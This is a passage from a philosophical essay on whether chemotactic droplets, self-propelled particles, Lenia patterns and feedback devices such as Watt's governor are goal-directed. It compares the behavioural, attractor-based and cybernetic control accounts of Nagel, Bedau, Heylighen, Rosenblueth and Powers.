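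Decanol kills cells, so Holler and colleagues sealed the cells in small capsules of alginate, a gel made from seaweed, and placed a capsule in each droplet. *Escherichia coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* reliably survived the journey, but *Vibrio fischeri* and yeast did not. In one run, after the droplets had delivered their capsules, the experimenters added salt somewhere else and the droplets moved there too. The location of the salt determined where the droplets went, and the cargo had no effect on the destination.

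*Autoselective transport of mammalian cells with a chemotactic droplet* (Holler and Hanczyc, 2020) reports that capsules containing living lung cancer cells stayed on the droplet and travelled with it in 10 out of 10 trials for each of three cell lines. Empty capsules and capsules containing cells killed with bleach came off as soon as they were placed on the droplet, also in 10 out of 10 trials. This can look as if the droplet picks out living cells.

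The encapsulated cancer cells release surfactants, which make the capsule stick to the oil and let the droplet respond to salt. Liquid in which the capsules had stood for two days supported chemotaxis in all 10 trials. But living cells of another human line, HEK293T, barely changed the surface tension when Holler and Hanczyc encapsulated them. The droplet therefore sorts capsules by their surfactant, which living cells do not always release. Being carried also did not always benefit the cells, since one of the three cancer lines no longer multiplied afterwards.

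### Steering and changing speed

Catalytic particles pose a different problem because they propel themselves. A Janus particle has two sides with different surfaces. A common design is a plastic or silica sphere half-coated with platinum, which breaks down hydrogen peroxide in the water. This reaction drives the particle along. Čejková and colleagues list experiments in peroxide solutions with half-coated spheres of 1 and 1.6 micrometres and platinum-gold rods two micrometres long. They say only that such systems "display or may be capable of artificial chemotaxis". More peroxide usually makes these particles faster, and a change of speed alone can produce results that look like steering.

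Particles that do not steer can still drift, on average, up a fuel gradient. Suppose many particles start at one point in a narrow channel, move faster where there is more fuel, and reverse at random moments, equally often everywhere. Until they reach the ends of the channel, half will be on the richer side of the starting point and half on the poorer side. Those on the richer side will be farther from it because they have been moving faster, so an experimenter who averaged the tracks would report a drift up the gradient.

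If the channel is closed and the experiment runs for long enough, the result reverses. In the steady state, no more particles cross any point in one direction than in the other. The stream of particles going each way must also be equally strong all along the channel, since otherwise particles would build up somewhere. The strength of that stream is the density of particles, n, multiplied by their speed, v. So nv is constant, which gives

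n(x) ∝ 1/v(x).

Particles that move twice as fast in the water with the most fuel are only half as common there. They crowd together where fuel is scarce, as cars do on a slow stretch of road. This estimate ignores ordinary diffusion, which evens out the density somewhat. The same particles can therefore appear attracted to the fuel or repelled by it, depending on when the experimenter counts them.

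The clearest way to tell steering from a change of speed is to watch which way the particles point. Particles that start out pointing across the gradient will turn uphill more often than downhill if they steer, but equally often both ways if they only change speed. Random jostling by water molecules limits how well steering can work. It scrambles the heading of a sphere 1.6 micrometres across in about a second and a half, so a gradient has to turn the particle noticeably within that time. The time grows with the cube of the radius, so a gradient has much longer to turn a larger particle.

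An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a reaction. One with a radius of five nanometres would lose its heading in less than a millionth of a second, so it is hard to see how it could steer by turning. Some experimenters have reported that enzymes drift towards the substance they act on, and others that they drift away from it. Researchers also disagree about whether catalysis makes an enzyme diffuse faster. Confirming the drift would not show that enzymes steer, because solute can attract or repel an enzyme's surface just as it does a bead's.

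That last possibility also applies to the absorbing particle. It has no front or back, so it has no heading to correct, and its movement is not a random walk at varying speed. Its drift counts as chemotaxis because the gradient directs the movement, but the particle does not steer. Showing that a particle is chemotactic therefore leaves open whether it steers.

### From first movement to standstill

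Most of these experiments last minutes and capture droplets when they are most active. Recent work follows droplets until their motion dies down. Adachi and colleagues filmed single droplets of ethyl salicylate and paraffin for 30 minutes in a dish with no imposed gradient, with at least five trials for each combination of size and composition. The moving droplets traced circles, helices, back-and-forth lines or irregular paths. Most of the circling occurred because repulsion from the wall bent a straight course. As a droplet dissolved, it could switch from circling to moving back and forth, but the changes went only one way. A fairly simple set of equations, with driving forces and random noise, reproduced the overall behaviour.

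In *Artificial life of an active droplets system*, Scandola, Holler and colleagues (2025) put 50 droplets of the same kind in one dish and tracked them for up to five hours. Half contained red dye and half blue. The droplets passed through five stages, in the same order in different experiments. They began with fast, disordered movement, later formed temporary clusters, and ended almost motionless in a regular hexagonal pattern. Scandola and colleagues describe this as a "life-to-death" cycle. It happens because ethyl salicylate gradually saturates the water and the air in the covered dish, which weakens the gradients the droplets make. The final stage is close to equilibrium, and the droplets do nothing to delay it.

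The two dyes also made the droplets move differently. Experimenters commonly add dye so that a camera can follow a droplet, and the 2014 experiments and the cell-transport work used the same red dye as Scandola and colleagues. Some of the measured behaviour may therefore be due to the dye as much as to the oil.

Forth and colleagues judge droplets by three criteria: activity, the ability to turn energy into work; adaptiveness, the ability to switch between kinds of behaviour as conditions change; and autonomy. A fully autonomous droplet would process several inputs and select from a varied range of responses without outside help. Droplets do best on activity and worst on autonomy. Some contain oscillating chemical reactions, and theorists have argued that groups of these droplets could solve logical problems, but nobody has yet built such a system. Forth and colleagues also propose a droplet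 that would search for fuel where it is scarce and grow or divide where it is plentiful. They call this proposal speculative, although even a simple bacterium does something similar.

### Can a droplet be a model of cognition?

Droplets, catalytic particles and other materials that turn energy into their own movement are called active materials. Researchers including Hanczyc and Takashi Ikegami (2010) and the philosopher Patrick McGivern (2019) have suggested that such materials could be useful models of cognition in more complex systems. On this view, the materials might be minimal models, which leave out nearly everything about a system to isolate what produces a certain behaviour. The absorbing particle is a minimal model of uneven growth.

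There is a good case for the suggestion. *Metabolism and motility in prebiotic structures* (Hanczyc, 2011) describes droplets as possible "self-moving agents able to sense their environment". A droplet can reach a source, leave it for a new one and get through a maze. Experimenters can know almost everything about its ingredients, and they can change one at a time to see which behaviours disappear, which nobody can do as neatly with a bacterium. If cognition began with something very simple, a system of four or five chemicals is a sensible place to look for it.

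Critics can object that two things may behave alike without sharing the features that matter. A film of a clock face looks like a clock but doesn't help explain how clocks keep time. A droplet can explain an amoeba's movement only if it shares whatever produces that movement in the amoeba. Čejková and colleagues themselves write that artificial examples usually rest on mechanisms "completely different from biological movement". If that is true of the droplet, it has only a path across a dish in common with the amoeba, which doesn't explain why the amoeba takes that path.

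Defenders can reply that a model need not copy the mechanism of its target. Physicists often explain why very different materials behave alike by showing that most of their differences do not affect that behaviour. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2006 account of model-based science suggests a further reply, that scientists may first study a simple system for its own sake and only later ask how far it resembles the complex one. On this view, a difference in mechanism is also informative, because if a droplet reproduces some behaviour of a bacterium, that behaviour alone is not evidence of cognition.

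The droplet experiments don't provide enough support for the first reply. Its defenders would have to identify the structure that droplets and cells share and show that the remaining differences don't matter. Taking a similar route through a maze is not enough, since the beads at the T-junctions did that too. The second reply is stronger, but it makes the droplet a comparison case, like the untreated group in a medical trial, and a droplet can serve that purpose well without having any cognition.

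## Is it enough to reach the same end from many starting points?

A camera is enough to show that a droplet in a maze ends up at the acid. In the mid-twentieth century, several writers, including the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, proposed that goal-seeking is simply a pattern in behaviour that an observer could record in this way. Tugby treats their accounts as versions of one theory, which Nagel called the system-property view. On this theory, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. The definition doesn't mention purposes or intentions, so if it works, it reduces goals to ordinary causes and effects.

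### The behavioural account

Okasha recounts that Nagel arrived at the theory by rejecting two others. The first says that goal-directedness requires an intention. Nagel objected that a tadpole could not then be directed towards becoming a frog, because nothing in its genes much resembles a desire. The second theory, Mayr's, explains goal-directedness by a programme. Nagel objected first that the knee-jerk reflex follows a programme but seems to have no goal, and second that people judge that processes have goals without ever observing a programme. Okasha replies that the second objection confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. He is right, because behaviour can be good evidence of goal-seeking even if goal-seeking consists in something else. The mistake matters because this objection was Nagel's main reason for wanting a purely behavioural definition.

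Braithwaite called a kind of behaviour plastic if it would lead to the outcome in more than one set of circumstances. Sommerhoff was more interested in how a response matches its surroundings. In his terms, the two are directively correlated if a common earlier cause produces both and only matching pairs lead to the outcome. For example, an aircraft's course determines where it will be in ten seconds and also, through a tracking device, where an anti-aircraft gun points. The gun must match the aircraft over a range of courses the aircraft might have taken, so Sommerhoff's definition covers what would have happened as well as what did.

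Nagel's main example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change and bring the concentration back. The philosopher Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes such cases in terms of forces. Deflecting forces push a system away from an outcome and restoring forces push it back. The system is persistent if, within limits, equal and opposite restoring forces eventually balance the deflecting ones. An account of this kind also allows a system to hover around its goal or keep getting closer without reaching it exactly.

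Goals that a system never reaches are harder to account for. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The crouching is equally consistent with wanting a mouse or a bird. Defining the cat's goal by what it would have done doesn't solve the problem. The cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it might have ignored the mouse if its owner had offered it salmon at that moment. Adding "provided nothing interferes" makes the definition trivial if interference means whatever prevents the outcome. Tugby therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than a shorthand for it.

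These difficulties are milder for the absorbing particle because it responds to so few things. An experimenter can move the source of the solute and see whether the particle follows.

### Does the particle pass?

Suppose a source keeps the solute most concentrated at one spot in the dish, and let x be the particle's position along a line through that spot. Near the top of a smooth peak, the concentration is

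c(x) = c_max − κx²/2,

where κ measures how sharply the peak curves. The gradient at x is then −κx. Putting this into the formula for the particle's drift gives

dx/dt = −x/τ, with τ = (c_in − c_s)/(3Dκ).

The particle moves towards the peak from either side, and moves faster the farther away it is. If the gradient one centimetre from the peak is the same as in the earlier worked example, τ is a little under four days. In that time the particle covers about 63 per cent of the distance to the peak, wherever it started. Brownian motion keeps a 10-micrometre particle from settling exactly at the peak, but the particle typically stays within about a tenth of a millimetre of it.

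The particle's behaviour is therefore plastic, and it is also persistent in Bedau's sense. A steady current of 10 nanometres a second would carry the particle about 3.3 millimetres off the peak, where its drift would cancel the current. If the current stopped, the particle would return to the peak. The behaviour also passes Sommerhoff's test, because the position of the source determines both where the peak is and which way the particle drifts, and the particle reaches the peak only if its drift matches the peak's location.

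In a uniform gradient, by contrast, the particle drifts at 30 nanometres a second everywhere. A current of 40 nanometres a second would sweep it away, because no restoring force would balance the current. The particle would resume its climb only after the current stopped. So whether it is persistent in the stricter sense depends on the shape of the gradient as well as on the particle.

### The marble in the bowl

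A marble released in a bowl of thick syrup follows the same equation near the bottom, with a different value of τ. The slope pushes it back while drag slows it, so its distance from the bottom shrinks by the same fraction in equal intervals of time. If this pattern of approach and return makes the particle goal-directed, it makes the marble goal-directed too.

Few people would accept that conclusion about the marble. A pendulum slowed by friction raises the same difficulty, since it too returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. (He includes the frictionless pendulum, but a push would permanently change the width of its swing, so it isn't persistent.) Nagel admitted that his two tests apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He thought the concept of a goal would be superfluous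 if all of these processes had goals.

Bedau adds that the tests would lead us to misdescribe faults. Suppose a broken thermostat holds a bedroom at 35 degrees. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to that temperature, so under the theory its goal would be to keep the room at 35 degrees. But we want to say that it is failing to keep the room comfortable.

### Nagel's repair and Bedau's five readings

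Babcock accepts that the marble is very slightly goal-directed. Nagel instead added a condition, adapted from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. Within certain limits, the value of one at any moment must be compatible with any simultaneous values of the others. Babcock illustrates the idea with a torpedo whose jets can act separately, whereas a marble has no such independent parts. Okasha finds the condition "somewhat obscure". Bedau argues that Nagel doesn't make clear which variables have to be independent, and tries five answers.

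The simplest requirement is that at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, but it still counts some other pendulums as goal-directed. If the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, gravity and temperature both affect the swing, and neither determines the other. If the pendulum hangs from a balloon, changes in air pressure alter the balloon's height and hence, very slightly, the pull of gravity on the bob. Unpredictable changes in length or height surely don't give a pendulum a goal. Bedau adds that most real pendulums would also meet the requirement, since things like air resistance affect them independently of gravity.

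Temperature doesn't help to bring the bob back, however, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help to correct the blood. Perhaps goal-seeking requires at least two independent restoring forces. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it. Gravity and magnetism each pull the bob back towards its lowest point, but the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal either.

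A defender of Nagel might require the restoring forces to be coordinated as well as independent, since gravity and magnetism don't work together. That requirement excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water, not to each other. Bedau says some complicated equilibrium systems would still pass this test, though he argues for that in a different essay.

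Another possible condition is that the restoring forces must be independent of the deflecting forces. A pendulum fails this condition because, when someone holds its bob to one side, it pulls back exactly as hard as they pull it. But persistence itself requires restoring forces to balance deflecting ones, so the condition also excludes most genuine goal-directed systems, at least while they are working properly.

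Nagel's final version makes an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. He had in mind the governor of a steam engine, whose arms respond to the engine's speed only while they are connected to it. Bedau points out that the bowl also brings about a balance. If someone shatters it, nothing returns the marble to where the bottom used to be. I don't see a good reply for Nagel, because in both cases a law of nature produces the balance only when the parts are arranged in a certain way.

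The table applies the five readings to the absorbing particle near a maintained peak.

| What the condition requires | How it fails, according to Bedau | Absorbing particle |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | Admits too much | Passes, because temperature and the gradient both affect its speed |
| Two independent restoring forces | Admits too much | Fails, because only uneven uptake brings it back |
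| Restoring forces that are independent but coordinated | Admits too much and excludes too much | Fails, because there is nothing to coordinate |
| Restoring forces independent of deflecting forces | Excludes too much | Fails, because its drift comes to balance a steady current |
| The same, except for a balance that the system brings about | Admits too much | Passes, because breaking up the drop destroys the balance |

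Some of these verdicts would change if we altered details that seem to have nothing to do with goals. If the drop's surface also attracted the solute, diffusiophoresis would help push the drop up the gradient, and it would have two restoring forces, like the pendulum with the magnet. In a uniform gradient, the particle's drift would be independent of any current, so it would satisfy the fourth condition, but only because it doesn't compensate for the current at all. That is a poor reason to call it goal-directed. Nagel's requirement of independence therefore doesn't settle whether the particle is goal-directed, and it gives us no good reason to accept the verdicts it does produce.

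Bedau also considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that the causal connection between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. This condition seems to exclude the marble and include a guided missile. It would exclude the absorbing particle too, because uneven uptake shifts the particle without any intermediate steps. Bedau responds by imagining an apparatus that is complicated but has no goal. It is a set of linked pendulums with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

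That example is not quite fair to Van Gulick. The traffic affects the length of the band, but moving the bob doesn't affect the traffic, so the connection between the bob's displacement and the pull that restores it may be as direct as before. A better counterexample would put the complications between the displacement and the restoring force, as when a weight pushes on a long chain of levers with a spring at the far end. The spring's push returns to the weight through every lever, yet the weight has no more of a goal than if it rested directly on the spring.

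Bedau proposes that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something, and rejects complexity as the criterion. His argument is strongest against accounts based on behaviour, which are his main target. He says only in a note that accounts based on internal mechanisms, such as negative feedback, face similar problems. So the failure of Nagel's condition doesn't show that a system's organisation is irrelevant to whether it has a goal.

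### Goals as attractors far from equilibrium

On a more recent proposal, a goal is still a state that a system settles into, but only some of these states, called attractors, count as goals. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system will reach it. For a marble in a bowl, the attractor is rest at the bottom, and the basin includes every position inside the rim from which the marble, at its current speed, won't escape.

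In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen uses these ideas to explain the older tests. A system is plastic because its basin contains many starting points. It is persistent because it recovers from any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. The basin also helps explain how a system can fail, since a strong enough disturbance can push it out before it reaches the attractor.

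The marble still meets the conditions given so far. Principia Cybernetica Web similarly describes goal-directedness as the suppression of deviations from a goal state, and likens a goal to a stable equilibrium. Heylighen therefore requires the attractor to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no free energy is left to use. Bedau's equilibrium systems, by contrast, include anything that tends towards a steady state. The water in a mammal's blood stays at a steady concentration only because the animal keeps using energy from food, whereas the marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom of the bowl. Heylighen's restriction thus separates the blood from the marble by a real physical difference, which Nagel's condition could not do.

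Heylighen argues that suitable attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) develop this idea in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, using a mathematical theory of chemical organisations. A set of substances forms an organisation if reactions among them produce nothing outside the set and can replace each substance at least as fast as they use it up. Busseniers and colleagues prefer this theory to the better-known theory of autocatalytic sets, whose members help to produce one another, because they consider such sets too unstable and too dependent on their environment. They define goals, disturbances and actions in terms of changes to a reaction network. On this approach, a chemical system can have goals without being alive, but chemicals do not have goals merely because they react.

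### Does burning fuel make a difference?

A self-propelled droplet seems to pass Heylighen's test where the absorbing particle fails, because the droplet gets its energy from its own chemicals. But the particle's drift also uses free energy, which comes from the uneven solution. The particle alone has no fuel and fails, but the system made up of the particle and the source that maintains the peak stays out of equilibrium for as long as the source keeps working. Heylighen's definition needs a boundary around the system, and we can't tell from the particle's path where to draw it.

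The word "far" may help, because physicists often reserve it for systems driven so hard that flows are no longer proportional to the differences that drive them. The absorbing particle's speed is proportional to the gradient, so in this sense it is out of equilibrium but not far from it. The droplets that Adachi and colleagues filmed are better candidates, because their movement maintains the difference in surface tension that drives it.

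Suppose the droplet passes the test. In a uniform dish, its attractor is a pattern of movement, such as circling or going back and forth, rather than a place. If the attractor is the goal, the droplet's goal is to keep moving in that pattern, which is not what anyone meant by saying it seeks a chemical. When the droplet follows an imposed gradient, the fuel may provide the power, but the gradient determines where it goes. Two bodies could respond to the gradient in exactly the same way and differ only in where their energy comes from, and it is hard to see why that difference should settle whether either is seeking the highest concentration.

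The droplet's pattern of movement doesn't last either. In Scandola and colleagues' experiments, the droplets ended up almost motionless as the dish approached equilibrium, so the state that counts as far from equilibrium is only temporary. Heylighen could allow temporary attractors, as Barandiaran and Rama do in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. But they relate an organism's temporary goals to its continuing effort to maintain itself, and the droplets do nothing comparable.

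A candle flame also meets the definition about as well as the droplet does, though intuitively it has no goal. It burns fuel, settles into much the same shape however someone lights it, and recovers after a gentle puff of air. A stronger puff pushes it out of its basin of attraction and extinguishes it. Heylighen could accept the flame as goal-directed, but he would then have less reason to exclude the marble. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) reports that he excludes the marble because it doesn't show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

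Other theorists think being far from equilibrium is necessary for goal-seeking but not sufficient, so a droplet would need more than fuel to qualify. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, argue that self-organising processes tend to undermine themselves, as a candle flame does when it uses up its wax. They require processes that restrain one another, so that each provides conditions the other needs. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) attributes goals to far-from-equilibrium systems only if they also acquire information about their environment and use it to keep themselves in existence.

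### The objection from Lenia

Cool and colleagues object from the other direction. They argue that Heylighen's restriction excludes too much, and their examples are patterns in Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. In Lenia, each cell has a value between 0 and 1. To find the cell's next value, a computer takes a weighted average of the values around it and applies a fixed growth function to that average:

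A_next = clip[A + Δt · G(K ∗ A)].

Here A is the grid of current values, K ∗ A is the weighted average around each cell, G turns that average into growth or decay, and Δt is the step size. The clip operation keeps the result between 0 and 1. Under some rules, certain starting patterns become compact shapes that move across the grid and roughly keep their form. Researchers call these shapes creatures.

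Cool and colleagues tested how four kinds of creature responded when parts of the grid were hidden. A cell near a hidden region averages only the visible cells, with their weights scaled up to compensate. The researchers placed each creature at the centre of ten layouts, facing each of 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the hidden regions or travel along their edges, which Cool and colleagues call agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. The fourth kind usually died, meaning its pattern faded away.

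Nobody had designed the creatures to avoid anything. To find out why they turned, the researchers hid a small square of cells at different points on each creature's body. Hiding cells on the right flank generally turned the creature left, and vice versa. The points that produced the largest turns were next to points where hiding cells destroyed the creature. Large turns followed only slow recoveries in which the creature became badly distorted, then regained its shape but moved in a new direction.

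Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality. The creature returns to the same shape from many disturbed states, but not to the same direction of travel. They suggest that its goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern, and that it can avoid danger because the rule treats every heading alike. This freedom of heading does not guarantee avoidance. They acknowledge that a disturbance could have turned a creature towards the hidden region instead, and the fourth kind of creature had the same freedom but rarely benefited from it.

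The creatures meet many of the usual behavioural tests, but Lenia's rule has no explicit variable for energy, such as fuel or heat. Heylighen's restriction therefore excludes the creatures, however varied their behaviour. Cool and colleagues think it could exclude any system whose relation to energy is unusual, hidden or absent.

The electricity used by the computer running Lenia doesn't distinguish the creature from a marble in a bowl, because a computer simulating the marble uses electricity too. The claim that the creatures only simulate goal-seeking is more convincing for a simulated bacterium, which represents something outside the computer, than for a Lenia creature, which is simply the pattern on the grid.

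Heylighen's best response would be to restate his condition without mentioning energy, requiring instead that continuing activity sustain the attractor. A Lenia creature would meet this condition because it lasts only while growth and decay in its cells continue to balance, much as an animal's blood keeps its composition only while the body works. A marble at rest would fail it because it needs no continuing activity. However, the candle flame would also meet the condition, and the absorbing particle would still meet it only if we counted the source that maintains its peak as part of the system.

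Cool and colleagues prefer to drop the restriction and measure goal-directedness by the structure of a system's attractors and basins, for example by counting the ways the system can change while remaining the same pattern. They leave open whether such a measure is possible. If it is, it would place creatures, organisms and the ball in a bowl on one scale. The absorbing particle would probably be very close to the ball, since the same equation describes how each returns to its resting place.

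## What does control add to dynamics?

A marble in a bowl and a homing torpedo both approach an end state, but an engineer would say that only the torpedo controls anything. A system controls a variable when it uses a signal about that variable to alter an action that affects it, so that deviations from some value shrink. If goal-seeking consists in control, the solution to the equilibrium problem may lie in the system's internal workings, which the behavioural accounts left out.

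### Purpose as negative feedback

The proposal goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Rosenblueth and his colleagues define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, like that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

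Rosenblueth and his co-authors say that not all machines are purposeful. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement has no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also fire at random. When a torpedo homes on a ship, signals from the ship correct its course on the way. They call this negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error governs what the torpedo does next. They say that all purposeful behaviour requires it, yet they also list purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement. The two statements are compatible only if a signal before the strike is enough to meet the feedback requirement. They reserve "teleological" for behaviour that is corrected by signals while it is under way.

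In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected that, under the essay's definitions, a motionless object would exhibit behaviour whenever other things moved around it. This is true, but it is a minor problem because such behaviour would count as passive. His objection to the word "correlation" is more serious. The essay never defines it, and in the ordinary sense any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated. A driverless car that runs into a tree with its engine on would then seem to count as purposeful, since it has moved under its own power and ended up in a definite spatial relation to the tree. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

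Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that their critic seemed to object to almost everything in the essay. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes an example from their reply in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver.

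It makes very little difference to the car's path. Either way the car turns because the man has moved, and it would have turned the other way if he had dodged the other way. The car that hit the tree would not have turned if the tree had stood elsewhere. So the example answers the worry about correlation, but only by explaining the turn entirely through feedback, with no role for the "final condition". It doesn't answer the question of ownership, because the mechanical car's goal may still be its designer's. It also wouldn't persuade anyone who accepts the view in Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* that an agent acts with purpose when its expectation determines the action. But that standard excludes both the bacterium and the drop, so it can't help us tell them apart.

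### Inside Watt's governor

The speed governor that James Watt invented for the steam engine in 1788 is a physical example of negative feedback. The engine turns a vertical shaft with a metal ball hanging on an arm at each side. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls sink and the valve opens.

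If the arms are light and hang from the centre of the shaft, the balls settle at a depth below the pivot of

h = g/ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the shaft's speed in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute, h is 24.8 centimetres, and at 63 turns it is 22.5. A rise of 5 per cent in speed therefore lifts the balls by 2.3 centimetres. Suppose that this much movement takes the valve from fully open to nearly shut. Then the engine will run at about 60 turns a minute under its heaviest load and about 63 with hardly any. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes the speed as constant, but in a governor this simple it has to sag a little under load, because only a lower speed keeps the valve further open.

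The governor measures the engine's speed and alters the flow of steam. Its reference value, the speed towards which it corrects, is harder to find because no part of the machine stores a number. The linkage determines how far the valve opens at each ball height, so changing the length of a rod changes the speed at which the engine settles. A toilet cistern works the same way. Its float rises with the water until it shuts the inlet valve, and moving the float along its arm changes the water level at which the valve shuts.

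We can break the governor in two places. If the belt that turns its shaft snaps, the balls drop, the valve opens fully and the engine races. If someone unhooks the rod to the valve, the balls still rise and fall with the engine's speed but no longer move the valve. The engine then settles at whatever speed lets friction and load balance the steam. Bedau's shattered bowl also stops correcting the marble's position, but a bowl has no counterpart to the unhooked rod, because nobody can disconnect the push that the marble's displacement produces and still have the displacement register somewhere.

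### How much correction?

Suppose a steady force d pushes the marble sideways. At a distance x from the bottom, the bowl pushes it back with a force kx, where k is the stiffness. The marble comes to rest where the forces balance, at x = d/k. Now add a sensor that reports x and a motor that pushes the marble back with a further force of Gkx. The balance becomes d = kx + Gkx, so

x = d/[k(1 + G)].

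G is the loop gain, the size of the correction the loop returns for each unit of deviation. For a five-gram marble in a small bowl, k might be 1 newton per metre, so a force of 0.01 newtons moves the marble 1 centimetre. A gain of 9 reduces that to 1 millimetre, and a gain of 30 reduces it to about a third of a millimetre.

People can achieve gains of that size. In an experiment by the control theorist William Powers, a computer randomly disturbed a bar of light that moved up and down on a screen, and practised subjects used a stick to oppose the disturbance. Powers (1978) reports in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that the gain was typically at least 30, which means their movements cancelled about 97 per cent of the disturbance.

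However, a small displacement does not prove that there is a controller. A steeper bowl with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would also hold the marble to 1 millimetre. To tell the two apart, we have to test whether the small displacement depends on a sensor. The controlled marble moves out to 1 centimetre when we unplug its sensor, whereas the steeper bowl holds the marble without one.

A controller and a marble in a bowl also fail differently. A marble may swing past the bottom, but each swing is smaller than the last because the marble has only the energy the push gave it and loses some as it moves. A controller has its own energy supply, so its swings can grow. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard and eventually misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum whose hand shakes more and more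 as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

Powers calculates how slowly a controller must act to avoid this. If a controller with a gain of 30 works in steps and applies its full correction each time, every step reverses the deviation from the steady state and makes it 30 times larger. If its output moves only 1/31 of the way towards the computed value at each step, the deviation disappears after one step. At 2/31, the controller oscillates forever. The absorbing particle can't fail like this because it has no delay and almost no momentum to carry it past the peak.

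### Finding out what a system controls

Powers's test for a controlled variable starts with a guess about what a system is keeping steady. The experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, applies the disturbance, and looks for a much smaller change than the calculation predicts. The experimenter then looks for the action that opposes the disturbance. Finally, the experimenter stops the system from sensing the variable. If the system was controlling it, the opposition should disappear.

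Suppose an animal gets one food pellet for every 10 presses of a lever and settles at 20 presses a minute, which earns it two pellets. If it is controlling its rate of food, we can predict from this one observation how fast it will press under other conditions. If a pellet requires 15 presses, the animal should press 30 times a minute. If a pellet requires 10 presses again but the experimenter adds half a pellet a minute free, the animal should press 15 times a minute. With two free pellets a minute, it should stop. Powers says that experiments show this pattern, except that on extreme schedules the effort becomes a disturbance.

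The test depends on an accurate initial prediction. A breeze that moves the marble 1 centimetre in its bowl would have blown it off a flat table. Someone who left the bowl out of the calculation would conclude that the marble controls its position. Only the last step of the test exposes the mistake, because the marble has no sense of position to block.

Powers also insists that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does or what an onlooker cares about. This helps answer Bedau's objection that the behavioural account assigns the wrong goal to a faulty system. Suppose the thermostat holding a bedroom at 35 degrees has its dial at 20 but a sensor that reads 15 degrees too low. The thermostat is keeping the reading at 20, so we can attribute the overheating to the sensor without concluding that the thermostat's goal was 35 degrees.

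### Four possible marks of control

At least four features might separate control from mere dynamics. The table shows how they apply to three familiar cases.

| Possible mark | Marble in a bowl | Watt's governor | On-off thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal separable from the action | No, displacement and push go together | Yes, the height of the balls | Yes, the sensor's reading |
| An independent energy supply that the signal only gates | No, the push supplies the energy for the return | Yes, the steam | Yes, the heater's fuel or current |
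| A reference value that can change without rebuilding | Doubtful, though someone could tilt the bowl | Yes, through the linkage | Yes, through the dial |
| Correction that grows with the error | Yes | Yes | No, the heater is either on or off |

Correction that grows with the deviation is the least useful of the four criteria. The marble has it and the on-off thermostat lacks it, so it is neither sufficient nor necessary for control.

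An adjustable reference value is good evidence of control, but control doesn't require one, since a thermostat with its dial glued in place still controls the temperature. Powers argues that machines and organisms differ in what adjusts this value. Engineers give a machine a reference input so that a user can set it, whereas processes inside an organism set its reference values, which an experimenter can infer only from what the organism keeps steady. In his tracking task, a subject could decide to hold the bar a little above the centre, and an experimenter would record this as error. Adjustability is hard to apply as a test of control because tilting the bowl also moves the marble's resting place. However, tilting changes the forces on the marble, while turning a dial changes only what the heater responds to.

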